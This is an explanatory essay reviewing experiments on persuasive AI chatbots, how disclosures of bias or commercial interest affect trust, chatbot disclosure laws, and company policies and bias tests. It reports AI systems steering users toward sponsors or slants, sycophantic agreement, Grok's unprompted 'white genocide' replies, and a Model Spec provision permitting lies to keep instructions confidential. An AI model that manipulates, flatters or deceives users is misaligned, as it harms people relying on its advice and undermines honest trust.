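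More skepticism would have been justified, because the chatbot promoted a provider chosen at random, so its recommendation alone was no evidence about which was better. Averaged over the cases where it promoted the better provider and the worse one, about 63 percent of the bank chatbot's users chose the better provider, almost the same as with no advice. Even among investors who had invested the most, 88 percent chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot argued for the wrong provider.

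The bank's chatbot also had far more influence than ordinary people with the same disclosed interest. Investors might have distrusted the humans' motives more, but every human adviser worked for a bonus, so the experiment can't test this. Better arguments are at least part of the explanation. When GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, rated how persuasive each transcript was, it gave AI advisers an average of 6.2 out of 9 and humans 4.7. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the AI advisers' lead in successful advice from 12.2 points to 2.2. However, GPT-5 mini also wrote the AI advice and may have rated its own style more highly. When Greubel and colleagues also adjusted for features of the language, a lead of 6.3 points remained.

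### Profit motives and sales assistants

Research on sales assistants gives more support to the disinterest view. In five experiments, *Something Smells Fishy* found that people considered a sales message more credible when it came from an AI than from a human, because they thought the AI was less likely to have hidden motives. The AI's advantage shrank when people saw information about the company, which reminded them that the company might have motives. This matches the prediction that a motive cue should reduce a chatbot's credibility more than a salesman's.

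The same pattern may extend to what people will pay. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that Matthew Farmer and R. Dustin Harding (2026) found that explicit signs of a profit motive can make people willing to pay less for products recommended by an AI than for those recommended by a human. Tannenbaum's firm has commercial ties to a sales chatbot, but this finding doesn't obviously help it.

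These results are harder to reconcile with the bank experiment, in which people knew about a company's interest and followed its chatbot anyway. People may rate a message as less credible without acting on their doubts. An investor who can't work out which fees are lower might distrust the bank's chatbot a little but have no better guidance. A small doubt can also lead someone to offer slightly less for a product, but an investor choosing between two providers has no such intermediate option.

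### Slanted suggestions while writing

An AI can also influence people without giving them advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set to suggest text arguing for one side as they typed. These participants' posts leaned toward that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterward.

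Some of the same researchers extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, and most didn't realize the suggestions were biased.

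The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterward. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that neither approach reduced the shift in attitudes. This surprised the team because both had worked against misinformation in earlier research.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a process that could explain why the warnings failed. People using an AI writing assistant tend to stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ones it suggests. Suppose someone writing about the death penalty accepts a suggestion about deterrence and adds an example of her own. Because she helped make the argument, she may remember it as hers, and a warning about the assistant gives her no reason to distrust a paragraph she thinks she wrote herself. If so, slanted suggestions work even when people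 don't believe the source is impartial, and revealing the slant does little to stop them.

### How far the results disagree

The results of these experiments differ less than their conclusions about whether a warning or disclosure mattered. The table shows how much of a chatbot's persuasive effect each warning or disclosure removed. For the books, that effect is the persuasive chatbot's 34.4-point lead over the neutral one. Negative numbers mean that the chatbot became more persuasive.

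| What people learned | Experiment | Loss of persuasion (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT leans toward the other party, with details about Altman | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28 | 16 to 40 |
| ChatGPT leans toward the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23 | 9 to 35 |
| AI systems may be biased in some direction | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2 | −12 to 17 |
| The AI will try to change your mind about a conspiracy theory | *Just the Facts* | 17 | −25 to 50 |
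| The chatbot promotes the books labeled "Sponsored" | Salvi and colleagues | 17 | −3 to 36 |
| The bank may gain from your choice | Greubel and colleagues | −4 | −21 to 14 |

Only the intervals for the two partisan warnings come directly from the researchers. The others are approximate, and most do not account for uncertainty in the size of the original effect.

The effect of announcing that an AI would try to change people's minds is compatible with the partisan result. A 28 percent loss in the partisan experiment would have been only about 3 points, too small to detect without roughly four or five times as many people.

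The book experiment can't rule out a 28 percent loss either, since that would be just under 10 points and the interval extends to 12.5. Its best estimate is a loss of about a sixth, the same as for the announced aim. Neither result is strong evidence that people ignore a motive once they know about it.

The bank experiment conflicts with the partisan result, because a 28 percent loss in the bank experiment would have been about 15 points. The undirected warning also had clearly less effect than the partisan ones. So the differences are partly real, and the partisan warnings must have had something that the bank's disclosure lacked.

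### Why a partisan warning may work better

People may react to hostility more than to self-interest. A bank that wants a bonus isn't hostile to its customers, whereas a chatbot that favors the other party seems to be. DiGiuseppe and Robison think that their warnings set off partisan motivated reasoning. This would explain why people argued back, and why they resisted even arguments that ran against ChatGPT's supposed slant. But the warnings should then have had the most effect on strong partisans and people who especially disliked the other party, and the effect on these groups wasn't significantly larger. Also, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot lost about half its effect when people were shown its persuasive instructions, even though no hostile party was mentioned.

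The warnings also differed in whether they revealed the direction of the AI's bias. The undirected warning didn't say which way AI leans, and the bank's customers didn't know which provider would earn the bank a bonus. Both groups had reason to doubt the AI but no simple way to correct for its bias. The bank's customers could have inferred the direction, since a chatbot serving the bank would presumably recommend whichever provider paid the bank, but apparently few did. Naming that provider would test whether the missing direction mattered. But the book labels identified what the chatbot was promoting and still had no clear effect.

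Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels as facts about the books, not about the chatbot's advice. A reader who learns that a novel is sponsored may discount the praise for it. She is less likely to wonder why the chatbot said so little about the other four books, and even if she does, she can't learn from the label what the chatbot left out. The partisan warnings, by contrast, cast doubt on everything ChatGPT was about to say. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the readers who saw labels had also received a general warning about the chatbot, and the bank's disclosure was about the adviser but had no effect.

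Differences in stakes don't explain much. People choosing a free book had little to lose, but so did the investors, who by the experiment's payment formula lost less than 10 pence on average by choosing the worse provider. The people discussing economics reacted the most, although they had no money at stake. Because the stakes were low in all of these experiments, they don't show what someone would do after learning that a chatbot earns a commission on a mortgage.

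Perhaps it matters more whether people already had an opinion. Participants in the partisan experiment already had views about rent control or tax cuts, so a warning could prompt them to defend those views. The readers and investors had no favorite book or provider to defend, so even when they doubted the chatbot, they had few arguments to counter its arguments, and some may have followed it because they had no better basis for choosing. However, people who said they knew a lot about their economic topic didn't react significantly more to the warnings than people who said they knew little, which weighs against this explanation.

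An experiment could separate several of these explanations by keeping the conversation the same and changing only the motive people are told about. Suppose ChatGPT argues against rent control. Researchers could tell some people beforehand that a landlords' association is paying for the conversation, others that ChatGPT leans toward the other party, and others that it leans toward their own. If hostility is what matters, a lean toward the other party should reduce ChatGPT's persuasiveness the most, and a lean toward people's own party might even increase it. If people discount arguments from any source with a known interest in the conclusion, the landlords' funding should reduce persuasiveness at least as much as a lean toward the other party.

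## What disclosures can correct

A useful disclosure lowers people's belief in slanted claims more than their belief in sound ones. A drop in persuasion alone therefore doesn't show that a disclosure has worked.

In the worked model, suppose a notice tells a shopper that a retailer may have set its chatbot to promote the expensive laptop. She should then trust a recommendation of that laptop less, but trust a recommendation of the cheap one as much as before. If the notice only makes her generally wary, she will doubt both recommendations and lose the benefit of good advice.

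### Five kinds of notice

Notices differ in what they give the shopper reason to doubt.

| What the notice reveals | Example | What she has reason to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The source is an AI | "You are chatting with an AI" | Nothing specific; it depends on what she thinks of AI |
| It may err | "AI can make mistakes" | Every claim, about equally |
| It aims to persuade | "This assistant promotes certain products" | Its choice of facts, in a direction she has to guess |
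| Who pays | "A laptop maker sponsors this assistant" | Claims that help the sponsor |
| Which way it leans | "This assistant favors expensive models" | Praise for expensive laptops and criticism of cheap ones |

A disclosure addresses a chatbot's agenda only if it reveals an intent to persuade, a sponsor or a bias, though a bias can also come from training text without anyone intending it. A warning about possible mistakes can even lead a shopper to check facts the chatbot got right when she should be asking which products it left out.

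Knowing who pays for an AI's advice helps a user only if she can work out what the payer wants her to do. That is easy when the payer is a laptop maker and harder when it is a bank that sells several funds. A disclosure that says which way the advice is biased saves her this step, but she still has to decide how far to discount the advice.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Researchers have studied this problem for longer in people than in AI. An adviser has a conflict of interest when a professional duty, such as giving a patient good advice, clashes with a private interest, such as a payment from a drug company. Regulators often require the adviser to disclose the conflict.

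Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosure can make matters worse. They had 147 Carnegie Mellon students play a game with six jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer their estimates were to its value. Others, the advisers, examined the jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value for an estimator to read.

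Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while the rest had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Half of the estimators paired with conflicted advisers read about the incentive in large bold type just below the adviser's suggestion, and the other half learned nothing about it. The table shows averages from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

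| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated their private estimates by about $3.30 when their conflict was hidden and by about $7.10 when it was disclosed. Cain and his coauthors suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect estimators to discount what they say, and that they may also feel morally licensed to mislead someone who has been warned.

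Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more, but the suggestions rose by $4. The extra discounting wasn't statistically significant. The estimators' errors grew significantly, and their earnings fell by about a fifth, which narrowly missed significance.

Whether the estimators discounted too little depends on what their guesses are compared with. Almost everyone underestimated the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so the average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off. The discounting looks insufficient only when compared with impartial advisers' own estimates, which averaged about $15.70. When the conflict was hidden, suggestions were $2.00 too high on average and guesses were $1.35 too low, so estimators discounted too much. Cain acknowledges this weakness.

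A second experiment avoided that problem by using the sale prices of four houses near the campus, which people judged more accurately. It had 261 participants. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers copied out the disclosure by hand. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had a hidden one and $255,000 when they disclosed it. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, and this tended to bring their estimates closer to the truth. But the advice was so much worse that disclosure affected earnings much as it had with the coins.

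A chatbot presumably feels no guilt that a disclosure could relieve, but it could still exaggerate more after one. Suppose a retailer tests several sets of instructions for its chatbot and keeps whichever sells the most expensive laptops. Once shoppers see a notice, the retailer will keep whichever instructions work best on shoppers who have seen it, even if nobody at the company means to counteract the notice. In the experiments that told people a chatbot's motive, the researchers fixed the instructions, so no seller could adapt them to the disclosure. Those experiments may therefore overstate how much a disclosure would protect people in a real market.

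People may also struggle to correct for a slant even when they are told its direction. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after showing them a figure 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, and others that this person wanted it too low. The rest read that the figure was random, or that its source might have wanted to sway them in one direction or the other. The students' answers stayed close to the figure they had seen, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. With about 14 students for each combination of figure and warning, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But it suggests that a shopper who hears "this laptop is worth $1,500" may still be influenced by the number after learning that the speaker wanted her to overpay.

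### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

Disclosure can also make people follow advice that they trust less. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 passersby in Pittsburgh and offered half of them a choice between two die-roll lotteries, A and B. Nearly everyone in a pretest had preferred the prizes in A. An adviser recommended one lottery and watched the other person choose. Most advisers got a roll of their own only if that person chose B.

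When an adviser stood to gain if people chose lottery B but didn't tell them, 42 percent chose it. When the adviser disclosed this in writing, 76 percent did. Both groups could see all the prizes, so people weren't deferring to the adviser's knowledge. Among those whose adviser recommended B, disclosure lowered trust from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale but raised discomfort about refusing from 2.57 to 3.14. Sah and her coauthors call this a panhandler effect, because "I gain if you choose B" can sound like "please choose B". In a second experiment, where lottery A was worth about two and a half times as much as B, disclosure raised the share choosing B from 30 percent to 75 percent.

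The pressure was weaker when the information came from someone else. In a third experiment, 75 percent of people chose B when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 53 percent when they read about it in their own instructions and the adviser didn't know they had. People also felt less pressure when they could decide in private or change their minds later. But 53 percent is still higher than the 42 percent who chose B in the first experiment, without any disclosure. The lotteries differed slightly, but these results don't suggest that a notice from a third party protected people, only that it did less harm than disclosure by the adviser.

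*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found that people worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation.

These results give some reason to expect disclosures to work better for chatbots than for people. A shopper usually makes her decision alone, can close the window without an excuse, and is less likely to worry about hurting a chatbot's feelings. She may still feel some pressure if the chatbot is designed as a friend or companion, especially if the chatbot itself makes the disclosure.

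*Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports experiments in which a blogger who disclosed a conflict of interest became more persuasive, because readers took the disclosure as a sign of expertise. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about what the disclosure meant. People might likewise take a notice that a bank runs a chatbot as a credential, which could be one reason the bank's chatbot in the investment experiment lost no influence.

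### When disclosure has worked

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. Koch and Schmidt found this effect when listeners learned the true values afterward and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found it when listeners could punish advisers for bad advice. In a study by Sah, the effect depended on a professional norm of putting clients first, as in medicine.

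Cain and Banker doubt that these conditions are common. Koch and Schmidt told advisers the true value to within a narrow range, so listeners often learned that an adviser had lied, not just that the adviser might be biased. In Church and Kuang's experiment, any listener who chose to impose a penalty could be sure it would fall on an adviser who had given bad advice. A doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug, by contrast, may sincerely believe it is the best one, and the patient can't easily prove otherwise. Cain was defending his own earlier results, but the objection seems fair. Church and Kuang conceded that real penalties would be less certain.

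Competition among advisers might partly serve the same purpose as disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can worsen a conflict of interest and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Chatbot users rarely have what made disclosure work in these experiments. The shopper will find out whether her laptop is slow, but not whether the one she didn't buy would have been faster, so she can't tell whether the recommendation was biased or just unlucky. In the coin experiment, even learning each jar's true value in the last three rounds didn't help estimators, although three rounds may have been too few.

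### When a warning goes too far

People over-correct when a warning makes them discount sound claims as well as slanted ones. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer that a vaccine doesn't contain microchips, then recommends the pharmacy's own brand of painkiller. A notice that the pharmacy profits from the conversation should make her doubt the recommendation, but it might also make her doubt the information about the vaccine, which she needed more. The warnings that ChatGPT favored the other party did similar harm, because they left people further from the consensus among economists.

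A general loss of trust is sometimes justified. A warning might cut shoppers' confidence in a chatbot's recommendations from 80 percent to 65 percent. Their confidence would then be more accurate if the recommendations are right half the time, but less accurate if they are right 80 percent of the time. Putting the same warning on every chatbot could therefore help the customers of a dishonest retailer and harm the customers of an honest one.

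To detect over-correction, researchers need to test both true and false advice, each with and without a disclosure. They could ask shoppers to choose between two laptops, one of which clearly suits their needs better. The chatbot would recommend the better laptop to half of them and the worse one to the other half, and half of each group would see the disclosure first. The table shows shoppers' average confidence in the recommended laptop for three invented results.

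| Result | Good advice, no notice (%) | Good advice, notice (%) | Bad advice, no notice (%) | Bad advice, notice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The notice does nothing | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Shoppers doubt everything | 80 | 65 | 80 | 65 |
| Shoppers doubt the right things | 80 | 77 | 80 | 55 |

The last two results would look like successes in an experiment that used only bad advice, while an experiment that used only good advice would make the notice look harmful or useless.

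Shoppers can get the last result only if they have a way to tell good advice from bad, so they should be able to look up specifications and ask the chatbot questions. Some of the good advice should also favor the expensive laptop. Otherwise shoppers could do well by rejecting all advice that profits the retailer, which would be a poor rule in a real shop.

Such an experiment needs a lot of people. If shoppers' confidence has a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 200 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a notice lowers confidence by 10 points overall. They would need about 800 for the same chance of detecting that it lowers confidence in bad advice by 10 points more than it lowers confidence in good advice.

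The bank experiment came close to this design, because its chatbots promoted the better provider to some investors and the worse one to others. The disclosure didn't name the provider that would earn the bank its bonus. It didn't make investors over-correct by following good advice less often, but it also didn't make them any less likely to follow bad advice.

### What the law requires

Most laws on chatbot disclosure require companies to reveal that a chatbot is an AI, but few require them to reveal whose interests it serves. The main European rule, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, requires companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know they are interacting with one, unless this is obvious (European Commission, *Article 50*). It also covers deepfakes and the marking of AI-generated content, but it doesn't require companies to disclose who is paying, any sales target or any slant.

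Most of these duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their content, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*.

The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI is partly meant to help them calibrate their trust, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which aren't legally binding. In most cases a single prominent notice before the first conversation is enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not. Riskier settings, such as financial or health advice, will probably require reminders. Even frequent reminders that a chatbot is an AI probably wouldn't help a shopper judge how far to trust its impartiality, since an honest retailer and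 a dishonest one would display the same words.

The guidelines go further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a trip or negotiating a contract. An agent should reveal whom it is acting for. This tells people whose interests it serves, but not what that party stands to gain from a particular deal.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading claims and omissions about a product's main characteristics. It also treats hiding a commercial purpose as misleading when the purpose isn't apparent from the context. A company could break this rule by presenting a chatbot as an independent adviser while using it to promote one brand. A chatbot on a retailer's own website has an obvious commercial purpose, so the rule may not require the retailer to disclose that it earns more on one laptop than another.

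The general US federal ban on deceptive commercial practices covers chatbots, but the rules written specifically for them come mostly from the states. The table gives three examples.

| Law | In force | What users must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, mental health chatbots | 7 May 2025 | That it is an AI; which messages are advertisements and who is behind them |
| New York, companion chatbots | 5 November 2025 | That it is an AI, with regular reminders |
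| Washington, companion chatbots | 1 January 2027 | That it is not human |

The entries for New York and Washington follow Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Both laws are mainly about safety, such as how a chatbot responds to someone who mentions suicide. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted 12 states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Tobey, Carr and Atleson expected the rest to take effect in 2027, although *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* dates Connecticut's to October 2026.

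Rules for ordinary sales chatbots are weaker. California requires a sales bot to identify itself only if whoever uses it intends to mislead customers into thinking it is human, in order to deceive them and encourage a purchase. Such intent can be hard to prove (DLA Piper, 2026). Utah generally requires businesses to disclose that they are using AI when a customer clearly asks. They have to volunteer this only in high-risk conversations about regulated services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

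Utah's law on mental health chatbots is the clearest example of a duty to reveal interests. The Utah Legislature (2025) prohibits these chatbots from advertising a product in a conversation unless they label the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or business affiliation. According to the National Law Review, they must also disclose agreements with third parties to promote the product. Companies may not use what someone types to choose which products to advertise to them. If a similar rule covered shopping chatbots, a shopper would learn that a manufacturer had paid for a recommendation. She might still not learn that the retailer earns more on a more expensive laptop, because that extra profit may not involve an outside sponsor.

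## How chatbots and their makers can make trust in them accurate

Most laws require only a notice that a chatbot is an AI, so companies largely decide whether users can judge its impartiality. A company can make its chatbot as impartial as people think it is, or show people how it is slanted. For example, a retailer could stop its chatbot from favoring an expensive laptop, or have it mention the retailer's higher profit whenever it recommends that laptop. If the retailer only made the chatbot look fairer, shoppers would be worse off, because they would trust it more without having more reason to.

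### Presenting more than one side

People often take balance as a sign of fairness. Shreya Dubey and colleagues, whose research PsyPost describes, built a news chatbot at the University of Amsterdam that offered eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science, and the other four argued against climate action or called climate change a hoax. In a sample of 177 Americans, people with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than people with weak ones. Because the two groups had similar views on climate change, the researchers ran a second study with 58 people, grouped by whether they believed climate conspiracy theories. The believers again trusted the chatbot more.

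The researchers suspect that believers found the chatbot fair because it gave their views equal standing. But every participant used the same balanced chatbot, so the studies can't show that balance caused the trust. Trust also didn't make believers much more open to the other side. In the first study, they opened about as many mainstream summaries as other participants did but spent less time on them than on alternative ones.

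Dubey warns that such a chatbot risks false equivalence, because scientists don't seriously dispute climate change. Giving science and its opponents equal weight misrepresents the evidence, so the balance that may have earned believers' trust also made the chatbot less accurate.

A message can also raise opposing points and answer them. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 543 people in China a false claim that pregnant women shouldn't get flu vaccines, followed by a correction. The one-sided version of the correction gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe, while the two-sided version acknowledged common worries before rebutting them. On a seven-point scale, belief that the vaccine is safe averaged 5.65 after the two-sided version and 5.34 after the one-sided one.

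The researchers attributed the correction to the chatbot DeepSeek, China's National Health Commission or an unspecified source. The two-sided version led by 0.47 points when attributed to DeepSeek and 0.15 when attributed to the commission, but differences that size could easily be due to chance. People believed the correction more when it came from the commission, and DeepSeek did no better than the unspecified source. Every group saw a correction, so the experiment can compare the versions but can't show how much either changed people's minds.

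This correction was true, but the same technique could make a slanted chatbot more persuasive. Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an adviser mentions only facts in favor of the expensive laptop. Otherwise, she expects a fair sample of facts, two thirds of which favor the better laptop. If she hears three facts, all in favor of the expensive laptop, her confidence that it is better should rise from 50 to 61 percent. If she then hears a fourth fact that favors the cheap one, she can rule out a one-sided adviser, and her confidence in the expensive laptop should rise to 80 percent.

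The fourth fact is evidence against the expensive laptop, but it makes her more confident in that laptop because the adviser looks fair for mentioning it. A retailer that understood this could have its chatbot admit that the expensive laptop is slightly heavier. Shoppers therefore can't treat balance as proof of impartiality once sellers know that shoppers look for it.

### Interests, omissions, sources and disagreement

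A chatbot could say when its maker has an interest that bears on the answer. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who is short of money and wonders whether to upgrade from the free plan. The recommended reply compares the plans and suggests that the free one may be enough. OpenAI's commentary notes the potential conflict of interest, but the printed part of the reply doesn't mention that OpenAI profits from upgrades. The reply aims to be impartial but doesn't give the user a reason to check it.

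Users can more easily take a conflict of interest into account when the disclosure appears beside the relevant advice rather than in a general notice. But people felt more pressure to comply when human advisers disclosed their own conflicts, so a notice from the shopping site might work better than one from the chatbot.

A chatbot could also say what it left out, for example that it compared only laptops the retailer sells and skipped two cheaper ones. This would help where the "Sponsored" labels on books didn't, because a shopper would know what to look for. The Model Spec treats selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts as forms of steering. Still, admitting a minor omission could make a chatbot look candid while it hides a more important one.

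Sources help people reject wrong answers, but they help less when a chatbot leaves out relevant facts. A chatbot comparing laptops can link to a reliable page for every fact it mentions and still mention only facts that favor one of them. Links can also make an answer more convincing to people who never open them.

A chatbot's agreement is more informative if the chatbot disagrees when the user is wrong. If a user is 50 percent confident that a plan is good, approval from a chatbot that endorses 90 percent of good plans and 80 percent of bad ones should raise her confidence only to 53 percent. If the chatbot instead endorses just 30 percent of bad plans, its approval should raise her confidence to 75 percent.

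OpenAI wants its models to be a "firm sounding board" and not to change factual answers to suit the user's opinion. But companies that do this may lose some of their users' trust, because people trusted an agreeable chatbot more than one that always disapproved. People might react better to disagreement that is warranted.

### What the companies promise

The Model Spec prohibits OpenAI's models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. The models also may not pursue revenue for OpenAI, and no user or business customer can override that rule. OpenAI doesn't even want them to pursue its mission of benefiting humanity on their own initiative.

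A business that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model has much more freedom. It can override the default of presenting political questions objectively. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. In another, a store's chatbot must not bring up other stores' products, and should steer customers who ask about them back to the store's own. Under the stricter rules for ChatGPT itself, other companies' customizations must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

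Asking a chatbot about its instructions may not help. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, when a business has explicitly marked the instructions as confidential, refusing to reveal them is better than lying, but even an outright lie is better than revealing them. OpenAI says this situation should almost never arise in normal use, and its usage policies prohibit some forms of deception. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update but mention no change to these Model Spec rules.

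Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage that counts being non-deceptive and non-manipulative as part of honesty, because people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world". *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes another passage, which says Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see its chatbot Claude, "rightly", as fair and trustworthy. The word "rightly" makes the goal calibrated trust, not just a good reputation. But business customers can set up Claude to reflect their own views, within Anthropic's usage policy.

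Both companies' promises are therefore weakest when another business runs the chatbot, which is also when the motive most resembles a salesman's commission. In a very small test, Tannenbaum gave GPT-5-nano, an OpenAI model, five invented shopping scenarios. The model proposed a concrete next step toward a purchase in all five when told to act as a sales representative, but in only two when told to act as a general assistant. It clearly chose the right product in three of the five either way, so in this test the sales instructions added pressure without improving the advice.

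### Advertising

By August 2026, OpenAI had expanded its ads in ChatGPT from the United States to countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan. Adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see them. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads don't influence answers, and that each ad has a label and appears apart from the answer. The blog Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* disputes the last point and calls the ads "barely-distinguished".

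OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads run on separate systems and that ChatGPT can't see them unless the user shares one. OpenAI doesn't allow political ads, or any ads near conversations about politics or personal health. If the separation works as described, an advertiser can't do what the persuasive chatbots in the book experiment did.

The conversation does influence the ads, however. OpenAI selects them partly by topic and, for users with personalized ads, may also use ChatGPT's replies. A shopper who has just read that gaming laptops suit her might see an ad for one directly below. The ad could seem to confirm the advice, though nobody paid for the advice. Ads also give OpenAI a reason to prefer conversations that attract advertisers, although it says it puts trust ahead of revenue and doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

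In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Most people in the Ipsos survey had expected ads to make them trust AI search results less. Trust may have remained stable because users believed in the separation, because they hardly noticed the ads, or because they already assumed that ChatGPT had commercial motives. Stable trust doesn't show that the answers stayed impartial. To show that, OpenAI could publish a comparison of answers to the same questions before and after companies bought ads.

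Anthropic instead promises, in *Claude is a space to think*, that Claude will have no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no product placements that users didn't ask for. This removes one possible agenda, but Anthropic still profits when people subscribe. It also used its lack of ads as a selling point in a Super Bowl campaign that implicitly contrasted Claude with rivals that carry ads. EMARKETER's *Anthropic bets on trust over ads in AI chat* notes that Anthropic left open the possibility of revisiting the decision.

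### What the companies have measured

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often the models comply, using 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the document. Compliance rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87 percent for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers, including its own. The test used fewer than three conversations per rule on average, and most were everyday ones, so it provides little evidence of how well the models follow any single rule, such as the one against having an agenda.

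OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model checked the answers for personal opinions, one-sided coverage, language that amplified or dismissed the user's view, and unjustified refusals. OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, especially liberal ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models.

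OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1 percent of responses were political, nearly 1 percent of those could be biased under this estimate. The main test also left out web search, where the choice of sources could introduce bias.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) compared several companies' models. Each model received 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as requests for one essay supporting a policy and another opposing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, thorough and well supported. Some models ran with their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

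| Model | Even-handedness (%) | Used a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97 | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94 | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66 | Yes |

Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic found that such prompts can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5 might have scored higher with one. The choice of grader mattered less. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92 percent of judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two models differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pleasant, neutral answer that didn't do what the user had asked. The models may share a slant, though, so their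 agreement doesn't prove that their grades are accurate.

A high score also doesn't mean that each user gets a balanced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46 percent of its responses, which is partly reasonable because many requests asked for one-sided writing. But a sycophantic chatbot that gave liberals and conservatives equally good arguments for what they already believed could look perfectly even-handed on this test. OpenAI's test would be more likely to detect this, because it penalizes answers that amplify the user's view.

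These companies also have reasons to want good results. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". But Anthropic released its test questions and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test on newer models.

### Grok and published instructions

Publishing a chatbot's system prompt lets outsiders look for instructions that would slant its answers. Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing the prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed the replies on an unauthorized change to the prompt.

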